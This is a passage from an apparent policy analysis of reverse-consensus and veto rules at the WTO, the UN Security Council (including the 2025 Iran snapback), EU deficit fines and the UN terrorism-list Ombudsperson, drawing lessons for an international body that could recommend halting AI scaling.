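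The wording of the deadline supports the United States, but the US reading would penalize the winning state for a delay that the judges caused. Members could have settled the question themselves. In 2012, Canada, Mexico and the United States asked them to declare that late reports in their disputes would count as Appellate Body reports. That decision needed an ordinary consensus, and some members indicated informally that they would not support it.

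### Appeals to an empty body

Members can't adopt a panel's report until any appeal is finished, so a losing state can now suspend a ruling indefinitely by filing a notice of appeal. Trade lawyers call this "appealing into the void". The reverse consensus rule still applies to adoption, but the appealed report never comes up for a decision.

In January 2026, for example, a panel ruled against the United States in a case China had brought over the Inflation Reduction Act. The panel found that the law's bonus tax credits for using domestic content broke three WTO agreements, as Naidu (2026) explains in *Into the Void*. On 24 February the United States blocked, for the 95th time, the proposal to fill the Appellate Body's seats. It also chose to appeal the tax-credit ruling to that body, Kanth (2026) reported in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*. The chair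 took the ruling off the members' agenda, according to *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* (2026).

Wikipedia's *Appellate Body*, citing the WTO, counts 32 rulings appealed into the void by April 2025. The tax-credit case brings the total to at least 33, more than the 28 reports that losing states blocked in GATT's whole history. Of the 32, 11 came from complaints against the United States and two from complaints it brought. The other 19 were disputes between other members, so many other governments have used the veto that the United States recreated. The veto is also easier to use than it was under GATT, when the loser had to object in front of the other members. Now the loser exercises a right of appeal that the rules give to everyone.

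Governments still bring cases, but fewer than before. They had filed nearly 600 by July 2020, or about 20 a year since 2000. The WTO numbers complaints in order, and one that Brazil brought against the United States in 2026 is number 646, so governments have filed roughly eight a year since mid-2020. The Appellate Body's closure may explain part of the drop, but the yearly number had been falling since the 1990s. IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* finds that panels have continued to follow the Appellate Body's earlier rulings. Closing the body has therefore not removed the interpretations that the United States objected to.

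Some winning parties now prefer to leave a ruling unadopted while they negotiate, since pressing for adoption might lead the loser to appeal. USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) describes one such case, in which members considered a decision that would let either party bring the report back later under reverse consensus, unless the other appealed first. China and Türkiye have likewise asked for more time over a ruling on electric vehicles, most recently until 17 December 2026. These extensions go beyond the 60-day limit on adoption, and members grant them by ordinary consensus.

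Brazil's complaint shows how much of the 1994 bargain no longer holds. It challenges extra US duties of 25 and 12.5 percent, imposed after investigations under Section 301, the law that other governments had hoped to restrain when they gave up their veto. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that on 24 November the United States objected to Brazil's first request for a panel. It cannot block a second request, because reverse consensus still applies to the creation of panels. If it loses, though, it can block the ruling's adoption by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

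### Interim arbitration and the reform talks

Some members have agreed to send their appeals to arbitration instead. Article 25 of the 1994 text lets the parties to a dispute use arbitration if they agree beforehand to accept the result, so members do not have to adopt it. In 2019 Canada and the European Union set out a plan to handle appeals between them this way, copying the Appellate Body's procedure as closely as possible. USTR accepted that members may use arbitration, but objected that the plan kept the practices it had been complaining about.

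The Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), launched in 2020, opens the same route to any member that joins. The European Union, China, Japan, Canada and Brazil belong to it, but the United States does not. It covers a dispute only if both sides have joined, so it could not help China with the tax-credit ruling and cannot help Brazil now. At the meeting in November 2026, several governments urged others to join.

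Talks to repair the system itself have produced little. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) traces them from June 2022, when ministers set 2024 as the deadline for reforming dispute settlement. Marco Molina, a Guatemalan diplomat, began coordinating informal talks in February 2023 and had a draft ready a year later. A week after that, he reportedly lost his post as Guatemala's deputy ambassador, and his talks ended. A second round under Usha Dwarka-Canabady made some progress but missed the deadline. Ministers spent a day discussing WTO reform in Yaoundé in March 2026 without a meaningful outcome.

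Molina's draft addressed the members' inability to correct rulings. According to Lamp, it proposed a working group that could suggest an interpretation for members to adopt, recommend that they agree not to treat a ruling's reasoning as persuasive, or record their differing views. The first two options would still need the members' agreement, which was the obstacle in the zeroing dispute, but the third would let a dissatisfied state record its objection without anyone's consent.

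In October and November 2026, members held information sessions on dispute settlement, one dealing partly with making panel reports final. The United States has said the system needs "fundamental reform" and that it will consider how far such reform is possible. Trade β Blog's *WTO members regroup in struggle to revive negotiations after long hiatus* (2026) quotes Norwegian ambassador Petter Ølberg, who had led the wider reform talks, as saying that members were stuck and that he was not really optimistic.

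On 24 November, Colombia made the 102nd request, on behalf of 132 governments, to start filling the Appellate Body's seats. The United States refused, and recalled that it had identified 56 examples of the judges creating new rights and obligations between 2000 and 2019. Under ordinary consensus, this refusal was enough to block the search for judges, although the 132 governments make up about 80 percent of the membership. That share is more than members would formally need to adopt an interpretation of the treaties.

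### The ordinary rules behind a reverse rule

The negotiators of 1994 made it almost impossible to reject a ruling but left two other defaults that favour the losing state. If members cannot agree on a judge, the seat stays empty, and if nobody can hear an appeal, the ruling stays suspended. Changing either default would have protected automatic adoption. The Director-General, who already picks the panel when the parties cannot agree on one, could also have filled vacant seats. Or a panel's report could have gone to the members for adoption whenever the appeal was not finished within 90 days. Losing states that blocked appointments would then have lost their own appeal, and the winners would have kept their rulings. But badly reasoned panel reports would also have stood, which governments had created the appeals stage to prevent.

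Staff and funding can also be weak points. When Canada and the European Union proposed their arbitration plan, the United States argued that the Appellate Body's staff had no basis for working on it. If an organisation's budget needs every member's consent, one member can stop its experts from working even when every seat is filled.

An expert body that could recommend a halt on AI scaling would need appointees and a budget, and states might well insist on some right of appeal. If appointments and budgets required ordinary consensus, a state opposed to a halt could block it without persuading every other state to reject it, either by keeping the body short of a quorum or by filing an appeal that nobody could hear. A treaty could prevent this by letting officials stay until their successors arrive, continuing last year's budget, and letting a recommendation stand if a review runs out of time.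 But if Pauwelyn is right that states accept binding decisions only when they keep some control elsewhere, each of these protections would make governments more reluctant to sign.

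## What happens when a restriction can be lifted only if every major power agrees?

WTO members wrote their reverse rule into a treaty, but the UN Security Council has something similar that nobody set out to create. Five of the Council's 15 members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. A binding resolution needs at least nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it, but not by abstaining.

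The veto makes UN Security Council sanctions hard to impose, and David Caron argued in a 1993 article, *The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council*, that it also makes them hard to remove. The UN Charter has no procedure for ending a resolution, and Caron concluded that resolutions do not expire by themselves. Each permanent member therefore has a "reverse veto". The United States, for example, can keep an embargo that has no end date by vetoing the resolution to lift it, even if the other 14 members want it lifted. Only the five permanent members have this power in the Council, whereas reverse consensus would give it to every member.

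Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, points out that members can also be wary of passing a resolution because it would be hard to undo. A permanent member that would accept an embargo for a year may veto one that it might be unable to end later.

### Rhodesia and Iraq

In 1965 the white minority government of Southern Rhodesia, a British colony, declared independence to avoid majority rule. The UN Security Council imposed partial sanctions in 1966 and almost complete ones in 1968, and set no end date for either. In December 1979, as peace talks in London neared agreement, Rhodesia accepted a British governor again. The United Kingdom told the Council on 12 December that the rebellion was over and that its duty to apply the sanctions had therefore ended. The United States lifted its own sanctions within days. African governments and the Soviet Union objected that only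 the Council could end the sanctions, and the General Assembly agreed. On 21 December the Council voted 13 to none to call on all states to end the sanctions, with the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia abstaining.

That vote ended the dispute without deciding who had been right. Under the British view, each state could stop applying sanctions once it judged that they had served their purpose, so a state that had never liked them could stop early. Under the opposing view, the Soviet Union could have prolonged the embargo after the rebellion ended. It chose not to, but the United States later used the same power to prolong sanctions on Iraq for years.

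The UN Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq in August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. In April 1991, after the war, it decided that the ban on Iraqi exports would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its long-range missiles. Any permanent member could therefore veto ending the ban. US officials said they wanted sanctions for as long as Saddam Hussein ruled, and in 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that disarmament alone should be enough to lift them. The US position gave Iraq less reason to disarm, or to prove that it had.

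Galbraith, citing Joy Gordon's history of the sanctions, says the US reverse veto kept them from being relaxed. The United States accepted one main exception, a programme that let Iraq sell oil from late 1996 to buy food, medicine and other civilian goods. The Council committee that supervised the sanctions worked by ordinary consensus, so the United States could also hold up individual purchases. It held up billions of dollars' worth of goods, often with British support, including water and electricity equipment that it thought might have military uses.

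The sanctions badly damaged an economy that depended on oil exports and imported food. Two successive heads of the UN's humanitarian work in Iraq, Denis Halliday and Hans von Sponeck, resigned in protest in 1998 and 2000. The number of deaths is much less certain. In 1999 UNICEF estimated that half a million fewer young children would have died if child mortality had kept falling as it did in the 1980s. Later surveys found no such rise in child deaths, and in 2017 the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded that Iraq's government had manipulated the survey behind the estimate.

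Support for the embargo also weakened abroad. Iraq earned about $11 billion by smuggling oil, much of it to neighbouring countries, according to an inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former US Federal Reserve chairman. The Council lifted most of the sanctions only in May 2003, after the United States and its allies had overthrown Iraq's government. The reverse veto had also kept in force the 1990 resolution authorising the first war against Iraq, and the United States cited that resolution in its legal case for the second. Galbraith writes in *The Security Council Resolution on the Iran Deal* that the resolution would presumably have ended before the second war if there had been a special procedure for ending it.

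### Caron's remedy and the turn to sunset clauses

Caron proposed that the Council write into each resolution a voting rule for ending the measures in it. He had in mind a large majority of the Council, with no veto. If a resolution required 12 of the 15 members to agree to end sanctions, any four members could keep them in place, but the United States could no longer do so alone. This reverse majority for continuing a measure would have given the elected members a real say. When Caron raised the idea with a lawyer at one permanent member's mission, the reaction was "quick and dismissive".

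The Council turned to sunset clauses instead. In 2000 it put a 12-month limit on an arms embargo against Ethiopia and Eritrea, and time limits on measures concerning Sierra Leone's diamonds and the Taliban. Sanctions on Liberia followed in 2001, with a one-year limit and a statement that renewal would depend on Liberia's compliance. The experience of Iraq had a lot to do with this, as the title of Lutz Oette's 2002 study of the change suggests: *A Decade of Sanctions Against Iraq: Never Again!*

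A sunset clause removes the reverse veto, because a restriction ends unless the Security Council renews it. But renewal takes a new resolution, which any permanent member can veto. In August 2023, Russia vetoed the renewal of sanctions concerning Mali, and they expired. Caron's rule would have denied permanent members both kinds of veto.

| Decision before the Council | If it adopts nothing | What one permanent member can do alone |
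|---|---|---|
| Impose new sanctions | There are none | Prevent them |
| End sanctions that have no end date | They continue | Keep them |
| Renew sanctions that have a sunset clause | They end | End them |
| End sanctions under Caron's rule | They continue | Neither keep nor end them |
| Continue sanctions relief after a snapback notification | The old sanctions return | Bring them back |

The Council did not always adopt sunset clauses. Its sanctions on North Korea and Iran, which began in 2006, had no end date. But it usually gives the experts who monitor sanctions a mandate of about a year, and this difference later mattered a great deal for Iran. In 2025, the Council extended the mandate of its Sudan panel to March 2026. Radio Tamazuj's *UN Security Council renews Sudan sanctions panel for one year* (2025) notes that several members wanted the panel's term to match that of the sanctions.

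### How the snapback worked

In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties to the agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), were the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, Germany and the European Union. By then the Council had adopted six resolutions against Iran, and the United States could keep all their sanctions in force by vetoing any resolution to lift them (a reverse veto). It would lose that power once the sanctions ended. If Iran then broke the deal, new sanctions would need a new resolution, which Russia or China could veto.

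The negotiators dealt with this through the snapback, which the Security Council wrote into Resolution 2231 on 20 July 2015. The resolution ended the old sanctions once UN nuclear inspectors confirmed that Iran had taken certain first steps, but for ten years the states in the deal could use the snapback to restore them.

Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) sets out the procedure for restoring sanctions. A state with a complaint first takes it to a joint commission of the parties, which has up to 35 days to resolve it. If that fails, the state can notify the Security Council that it believes another party is in "significant non-performance" of its commitments. The Council then has 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If no member proposes one within the first ten days, the Council's president must propose one and put it to a vote. The resolution needs the usual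 nine votes and no veto. If the Council does not adopt it in time, the old sanctions return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day, without a vote to restore them. The complaining state can stop the process by withdrawing its notification.

Members therefore vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions relief, whereas under the ordinary procedure they would vote on new sanctions. Russia would support that resolution, so its veto can't stop the sanctions from returning. France could make the complaint and then veto the resolution, restoring the sanctions on its own.

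Under pure reverse consensus, any of the 15 members could have restored the sanctions by objecting to continued relief, but under the snapback an elected member could not do this alone. Without a veto, at least seven members would have to withhold their votes from the relief. Abstentions count towards those seven, so a government that wants to stay neutral in effect helps to restore the sanctions. At the WTO, a panel of outsiders must first find a breach. The snapback has no equivalent body, and the complaining state needs only to believe that there has been a breach.

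The snapback also worked in one direction only. Once the sanctions were back, lifting them again would take an ordinary resolution, so any permanent member could use the reverse veto to keep them in place. Russia raised this objection in a legal note sent to the UN in *Letter dated 11 August 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i* (Polyanskiy, 2025). Russia claimed in the note that the UN would be imposing indefinite sanctions on a sovereign state for the first time. That is wrong, since the Iraq sanctions and the original Iran sanctions had no end date either, but Russia was right that the restored sanctions would continue by default.

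### Who may pull the trigger, and why it helped in 2015

Galbraith calls the snapback a "trigger termination", a clause that lets somebody other than the Council end all or part of a resolution. Any such clause must specify who may invoke it, what standard they must apply, and how long the termination takes. Under Resolution 2231, the five permanent members, Germany and, in theory, Iran could each invoke the snapback. The invoking state had to believe there was significant non-performance, and the termination took 30 days.

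The Council had used a few such clauses before, but they relied on neutral officials applying strict standards. In 1999, for example, it decided that certain sanctions on the Taliban would end once the UN Secretary-General reported that the group had handed over Osama bin Laden. Resolution 2231 appears to be the first to give individual states the power to trigger such a clause.

Drafters can trade off who may use the trigger, what standard they must meet and how long the delay lasts. Galbraith suggests that a trigger held by the Secretary-General, with wide discretion and a one-week delay, might be about as easy to use as one that requires two permanent members, a specific standard and a two-month delay. The first would probably look more legitimate. A single state is more likely to act arbitrarily, so it needs a stricter standard. By this test, Galbraith found Resolution 2231 lawful "with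 little room to spare", because any belief a state claimed had to be held in good faith. If good faith was plainly missing, other governments would have grounds to treat the trigger as invalid and refuse to restore the sanctions.

The snapback clause made agreement easier because the United States could give up its reverse veto without losing it permanently. A government that doubted Iran's promises did not have to predict how Russia and China would vote in five years. The clause also helped President Barack Obama defend the deal at home, where he told Americans that "America can trigger snapback on our own." The negotiators who most doubted Iran insisted on the clause, though nobody can know whether the talks would have failed without it. All 15 Council members voted for the resolution, and none questioned the clause's legality in the debate. In return, Iran got a time limit. If no state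 used the snapback by 18 October 2025, it would expire and the old sanctions would be gone permanently.

Caron had wanted to reduce the permanent members' power, but the snapback gave each of them more. Galbraith thought this deal justified that drawback, but recommended that the Council usually require more than one state to trigger a snapback. She also expected governments to use such triggers rarely, because doing so would hurt them politically.

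The United States, which had left the deal in 2018, made the first attempt in August 2020. Most other Council members dismissed it, arguing that the United States was no longer a participant. They treated the question of who could use the mechanism as a legal one, although Resolution 2231 did not say who should decide it.

### August and September 2025

By the summer of 2025 little remained of the deal. Iran had gradually stopped observing the deal's limits after the US withdrawal, and was enriching uranium to 60 percent purity when the limit was 3.67 percent. In June Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors. France, Germany and the United Kingdom, known as the E3, offered to extend Resolution 2231 if Iran restored the inspectors' access, accounted for its highly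 enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States.

The E3 notified the Council on 28 August, citing a stockpile of more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit. They acted then partly because Russia would take over the Council's presidency on 1 October and the snapback was due to expire on 18 October.

On 8 September South Korea, then president of the Council, put forward the required resolution to continue the relief. The next day Iran and the IAEA agreed on terms for resuming inspections, but the terms had no deadlines, and the E3 could not have checked Iran's compliance before the 30 days ended. The Council voted on 19 September. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records four votes in favour, from Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia. Nine members voted against, and Guyana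 and South Korea abstained.

The resolution fell five votes short, so nobody needed a veto. The outcome still depended on reversing the question. If the E3 had proposed new sanctions in the ordinary way, the same nine governments might have provided just enough votes, but Russia or China could have vetoed them.

Russia and China then asked for a vote on extending Resolution 2231 by six months, to 18 April 2026. According to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the "Snapback" of UN Sanctions* (2025), Russia's first draft would also have barred the Council from considering the issue during the extension, preventing the E3 from using the snapback. The sponsors dropped that clause, but Western members still objected that Iran would get more time without having to do anything in return. The extension failed on 26 September, with each government voting as it had before.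 The sanctions returned at midnight GMT at the start of 28 September, the evening of the 27th in New York.

Russia, China and Iran had already called the E3's notification "null and void" in a letter of 2 September. After the second vote, the Russian representative told the Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." Russia, China and Iran argued that the E3 had lost the right to use the snapback because the E3 had broken the deal themselves, by following US policy and keeping sanctions they should have lifted in October 2023. They also argued that the E3 had skipped the joint commission. Without a valid notification, they said, Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and ended the Council's involvement.

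The British representative replied that the resolution required only a notification from a participant that believed there was significant non-performance. This answers the first argument well, because the resolution does not require the complaining state to have a clean record, and the size of the stockpile makes it hard to doubt the E3's good faith. The second argument is stronger, because the deal does require a complaint to the commission first. The E3 had made one in January 2020 but then suspended the process, and Polyanskiy maintains that the commission never activated it. At the WTO, a panel or an arbitrator would have ruled on such an objection. Resolution 2231 did not appoint anyone to do so, so each government decided for itself whether the sanctions existed, much as Britain had done over Rhodesia.

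Iran said it would suspend its new arrangement with IAEA inspectors (Davenport, 2025, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). But its president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said Iran would not leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Sanctions without inspectors

Most Council members hold that the six old resolutions bind every UN member again. They ban uranium enrichment in Iran, restrict its missile programme and arms trade, and freeze the assets of listed people and companies. They also provide for the 1737 Committee, made up of Council members, to supervise the sanctions, and for a panel of experts to report violations. Just before the sanctions returned, the Iran analyst Behnam Ben Taleblu told RFE/RL (2025) that he would judge the snapback by whether Western governments could recreate the panel, which they were unable to do.

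The committee decides by ordinary consensus, and China and Russia deny that it exists. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), it held no meetings and had no chair in its first nine months. The UN Secretariat proposed eight experts for the panel and the United States proposed an update to the sanctions list, but the committee approved neither. China and Russia also blocked reports on the committee's work that the Council's presidents for March and June 2026 had drafted.

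They could not stop the Council from discussing the subject, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. In March 2026 Russia challenged the agenda and lost by 11 votes to two. In September the United States proposed extending the expert panel's mandate for a year and got the same 11 votes, but the proposal failed because the two votes against were vetoes.

| Date | Question | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
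|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | Continue the sanctions relief | 4 | 9 | 2 | Fails, so the sanctions return |
| 26 September 2025 | Extend Resolution 2231 for six months | 4 | 9 | 2 | Fails |
| 12 March 2026 | Adopt the agenda for a meeting on the sanctions | 11 | 2 | 2 | Passes, as no veto applies |
| 17 September 2026 | Extend the expert panel for a year | 11 | 2 | 2 | Fails because of two vetoes |

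The panel's mandate was due to expire on 26 September 2026, Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reported, and the panel had never had any members in its one year. The committee has no fixed term, as The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* notes, and neither do the sanctions. Russia had also vetoed an extension for the panel of experts on North Korea in March 2024. In both cases, a new resolution was needed either to end the sanctions or to extend the monitoring, so the sanctions continued after the monitoring ended.

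It is harder to tell how well governments obey the restored sanctions. By June 2026 the committee had received 13 requests for exemptions from the asset freeze. Governments have little reason to request an exemption unless they regard the assets as frozen, so at least some were applying the rules. China and Russia answered each request with a letter denying that the sanctions bind them. A VOA editorial, which presents the US government's views, accuses Russia of supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026, in breach of the restored arms restrictions. An expert panel would normally investigate such a claim.

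The wider economic effect is even less clear. The United States had reimposed comprehensive sanctions in 2018, so many companies already avoided Iran before the UN measures returned. Israel and the United States then went to war with Iran in February 2026, and by June the US was blockading Iranian ports. Any fall in Iran's trade since then could have several causes. Nuclear inspectors still could not verify Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium in September 2026, a year after the sanctions came back.

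Western governments have started looking for a way around the veto. After the September vote, the French ambassador said that France would study how to ensure that states apply the sanctions. One option is a monitoring team of France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, like the arrangement that followed the end of the North Korea panel, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026) reports that by 1 October the United States was pressing for a new multilateral monitoring body. A team of willing governments would not need Russia's or China's consent, but it would have a harder time persuading states that already doubt the sanctions are legal.

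The Council could have avoided part of this problem when it created the Iran panel in 2010 by making the panel's mandate last as long as the sanctions. Russia and China would then have needed a new resolution to end the mandate, and the United States could have vetoed it. Russia and China could still have refused to approve the panel's members, unless the Secretary-General had the power to appoint them. A halt on AI scaling would have the same problem if it continued by default but its inspectors needed a new vote every year.

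## Does a reverse rule make an expert body's recommendation stick?

Under the snapback, a government could restore sanctions on its own judgement. A halt on AI scaling would depend on an expert body's judgement, and the way its advice takes effect may change what it is willing to recommend. If governments can easily reject the advice, experts can propose an unpopular measure and leave ministers to turn it down. When advice takes effect by default, the experts come close to deciding the matter themselves, so everyone who stands to lose has a reason to pressure them, and they may soften the advice or stay silent. The longest-running test of this is the EU's system of fines for governments that borrow too much.

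### Fines for excessive deficits

EU governments are supposed to keep their annual deficits within 3 percent of GDP and their debts within 60 percent. The European Commission, the EU's executive, checks whether they do. If a government breaks the limits, ministers from the other governments, meeting in the Council of the EU, can set it a deadline for correcting the deficit and eventually fine it.

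Until 2011, a fine needed the support of a qualified majority of EU ministers. *Reforming the Stability and Growth Pact in Times of Crisis* (Seng and Biesenbender, 2012) counts 36 deficit procedures from 1999 onwards, none of which ended in sanctions. Ministers are lenient with other countries because their own may face the same procedure a few years later. In 2003, France and Germany gathered enough votes to block the Commission's recommendations to step up the procedures against them. The Commission went to the EU's court, which ruled that ministers could decline a recommendation but could not replace it with a text of their own.

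If Germany was the accused, the other euro countries had 184 votes under the voting weights of the time, and approving a fine took 136. France and Italy, with 29 votes each, could together block it. With a reverse majority, governments would need 136 votes to reject the fine. Seng and Biesenbender expected this to strengthen the Commission substantially, but their model assumed that the Commission always wants strict enforcement.

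The rule is in Article 6 of a 2011 regulation, under the heading *Sanctions in the Corrective Part of the Stability and Growth Pact*. Once ministers have decided that a euro-area government has not taken effective action to correct its deficit, the Commission must recommend, within 20 days, a fine of 0.2 percent of the country's GDP in the previous year. The fine counts as adopted unless a qualified majority of the ministers rejects it within ten days of the recommendation.

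Under the same article, ministers can amend the Commission's recommendation by qualified majority. The Commission can recommend a smaller fine, or none, because of exceptional economic circumstances or after a reasoned request from the government concerned. So the reverse rule protects a lenient recommendation as firmly as a severe one, because ministers need a qualified majority to raise the fine as well as to lower it.

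*Reverse Majority Voting in Comparative Perspective* (Van Aken and Artige, 2013) compares the fiscal rule with WTO dispute settlement and the EU's anti-dumping policy. *Avoiding the Inappropriate* (Sacher, 2021) cites Van Aken and Artige among the scholars who thought the reform had given the Commission more power over governments and wide discretion in interpreting the rules. These scholars were right about the formal powers, but the three systems also differ in who asks for a decision. In a WTO dispute, a complaining state wants a ruling, and an anti-dumping case usually starts with an industry that wants protection. No government or company has a comparable interest in seeing Portugal fined, and none can require the Commission to propose a fine.

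### Three chances to propose a fine

Sacher studied the cases in which a fine was possible after 2011, using documents, press reports and 22 interviews with Commission and national officials. In the first case, in 2013, ministers agreed with the Commission that Belgium had not taken effective action. This required the Commission to recommend either a fine or its cancellation, but it recommended neither.

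Olli Rehn, the commissioner responsible, argued that a fine would punish Belgium for its 2010 and 2011 budgets, although the new law took effect only in December 2011. This was a reasonable legal objection, and the Commission's lawyers also had doubts. But officials also told Sacher that Belgium had been cooperative, and that fining it would have looked inconsistent when France was about to get two more years to correct its own deficit.

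When the Commission assessed France in 2015, it found that France had made the required effort by one measure and had fallen short by 0.2 percent of GDP by another. The Commission concluded that it could not say from the available information that France had failed. About half a dozen commissioners wanted to find that it had, which would have led to a recommendation on sanctions. Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker sided with Pierre Moscovici, the economics commissioner, who favoured flexibility, and France got another two years. When reporters later asked Juncker why the Commission had spared France, he answered, "because it is France". Sacher acknowledges that this may have been a joke.

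The figures for Spain and Portugal in 2016 left less room for dispute. Spain had a deficit of 5.5 percent of GDP in 2015 against a target of 4.2 percent, and Portugal's was 4.4 percent. After weeks of delay, the Commission found both countries in breach on 7 July and, according to DW's *EU recommends Spain and Portugal fines* (2016), left finance ministers to decide whether they deserved a penalty. According to the Council of the EU's *Excessive deficit procedure* (2016), the ministers found on 12 July that neither country had taken effective action and that both had fallen well short of the effort asked of them. Their unanimous vote sent the question of a penalty back to the Commission, which had 20 days to recommend one.

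The Commission could propose the full fine (about €2 billion in Spain's case), a reduced fine, or none. On 27 July it proposed cancelling the fines for Spain and Portugal. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes cancelling sanctions against Spain and Portugal* (2016) called this somewhat surprising, because both the Commission and the governments had seemed to be heading for symbolic fines. According to DW, Moscovici said that even symbolic sanctions "would not have been understood by the public", and that this was a bad moment for them because doubts about Europe were widespread. Ministers decided on 8 August not to reverse the proposal, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Excessive deficit procedure*.

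The Commission also had to propose suspending part of the two countries' EU regional funding for 2017. EU Reporter noted that the Commission put this off until it had talked to the European Parliament. In *Fudging the Eurozone budget rules*, Transparency International EU described the outcome as sanctions of zero percent of GDP and thought it damaged the credibility of the rules.

### Did the rule make the Commission timid?

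In 2003, when governments had the final decision, the Commission recommended tougher steps against the two largest euro countries and sued when ministers refused. After 2011, when the voting rules favoured its recommendations, it never proposed that any government pay a fine. This would be expected if making recommendations take effect automatically shifts political pressure onto the body that issues them. Moscovici's concern about how voters would see a fine also fits this explanation, as does EUobserver's *EU lets Portugal and Spain off the hook*, which attributed the decision not to fine the two countries partly to fear of feeding euroscepticism.

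The comparison is weaker than it looks, though. The 2003 recommendations would have put France and Germany under notice, a stage short of a fine, so the Commission was cautious about fines under the old rule too. By 2013, the 2005 reform had also given the Commission more grounds for leniency, and the countries in trouble had just been through a severe recession, when a fine would have made their deficits worse.

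Sacher's explanation is that most senior people in the Commission considered fines inappropriate. They thought fines would hurt struggling economies and damage cooperation with governments that were making some effort, so they used whatever flexibility the rules gave them. The interviews support this, but officials have a reason to say they held back on principle, and Sacher accepts that other mechanisms could explain the same decisions.

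One of those mechanisms is fear of an override. The minutes of the Commission's meeting in July 2016 show Moscovici citing a broad European consensus for cancelling the fines and a wish to avoid needless divisions. If that consensus was real, ministers might well have found a qualified majority to reject a fine, and the Commission would have suffered a public defeat the first time it used its new power. A reverse majority protects a body from a few hostile governments but much less from widely shared reluctance. The Local named France and Italy, which hold two of the largest votes, as habitual opponents of sanctions.

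The fines that the EU did impose also make it harder to blame governments alone. The 2011 regulation lets ministers fine a country for misreporting its debt or deficit, but they have to approve the fine by an ordinary vote, without a reverse rule. On the Commission's recommendation, they fined Spain €18.93 million in 2015 over the Valencia region's accounts and Austria €26.8 million in 2018 over Salzburg's. These fines were small, though, and punished false figures, which few governments want to defend, whereas an excessive deficit results from choices about taxes and pensions that voters may have supported.

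The EU had few further chances to fine a government. The Commission considered action against Italy in 2018 and 2019 but dropped it after the Italian government became more cooperative, and the EU suspended its budget requirements in 2020 because of the pandemic. No government had paid a fine for an excessive deficit by October 2025. By then the EU had reformed the system and made the penalties smaller and more gradual. Since April 2024, a government that ignores a formal notice can be fined up to 0.05 percent of GDP every six months until it takes effective action, according to the European Parliament's *Excessive deficit procedure*. At that rate, the fines would take two years to add up to the old 0.2 percent.

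The reform left the 2011 regulation unchanged, so the 0.2 percent fine and the reverse majority remained in law alongside the new scale. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would revise the fine to match that scale. It acknowledges that the Commission had refrained from proposing sanctions even after the voting rule increased its role, and it assumes that lower amounts will make sanctions easier to use. They may, but in 2016 the Commission was free to propose a token fine and rejected that option.

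### Removing names from the UN's terrorism list

The UN Security Council keeps a list of people and organisations associated with Al-Qaida and, since 2015, with ISIL (Islamic State). Every country must freeze their assets, and listed people may not travel abroad. A committee of all 15 Security Council members manages the list by ordinary consensus. At first, removing a name also required consensus, so a single government on the committee could keep it on the list for years without giving reasons.

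In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the EU measure freezing the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because he had never had a fair chance to answer the case against him. If European courts kept doing this, EU countries could not carry out the UN's sanctions. Under this pressure, the Security Council created an independent Ombudsperson in December 2009 to review petitions from people who wanted to come off the sanctions list. In June 2011, in Resolution 1989, it gave the Ombudsperson's advice automatic effect.

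The Ombudsperson spends about four months collecting information from governments and about two more in dialogue with the petitioner, and both stages can be extended. The Ombudsperson then assesses whether there is enough information today to provide a reasonable and credible basis for the listing. The name stays if the Ombudsperson recommends keeping it, but if the recommendation is to remove it, the sanctions end 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all 15 members agree to keep them.

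The one exception is that, if the committee has no consensus, any member can ask for the question to go to the Security Council. The Council then has another 60 days to decide, and the sanctions continue in the meantime. A permanent member could presumably veto the removal there. That government would therefore keep its reverse veto, but would have to use it openly, which the old procedure did not require.

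By the early 2020s the Ombudsperson had completed about 90 cases, and roughly two thirds had ended with removal from the list. Kadi came off the list in October 2012. The committee had not agreed to override a recommendation to remove a name in any of these cases, and no member had sent a case to the Security Council.

A record without overrides can mean that governments respect the advice, or that the adviser avoids anything they would refuse to accept. The high rate of removals is evidence against the second explanation, since each removal meant that some government's case was found to be no longer good enough. This evidence is not conclusive, because the reports are confidential and outsiders cannot see how the Ombudsperson handled the closest cases. Many petitioners also had strong claims, because governments had added names quickly after the attacks of September 2001 and some of the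 evidence was thin or long out of date.

The Ombudsperson also could not avoid the question, because each petition starts a timetable that ends in a recommendation either to keep the name or to remove it. The Commission had more options, since it could find that France had probably made an effort or recommend a fine of zero.

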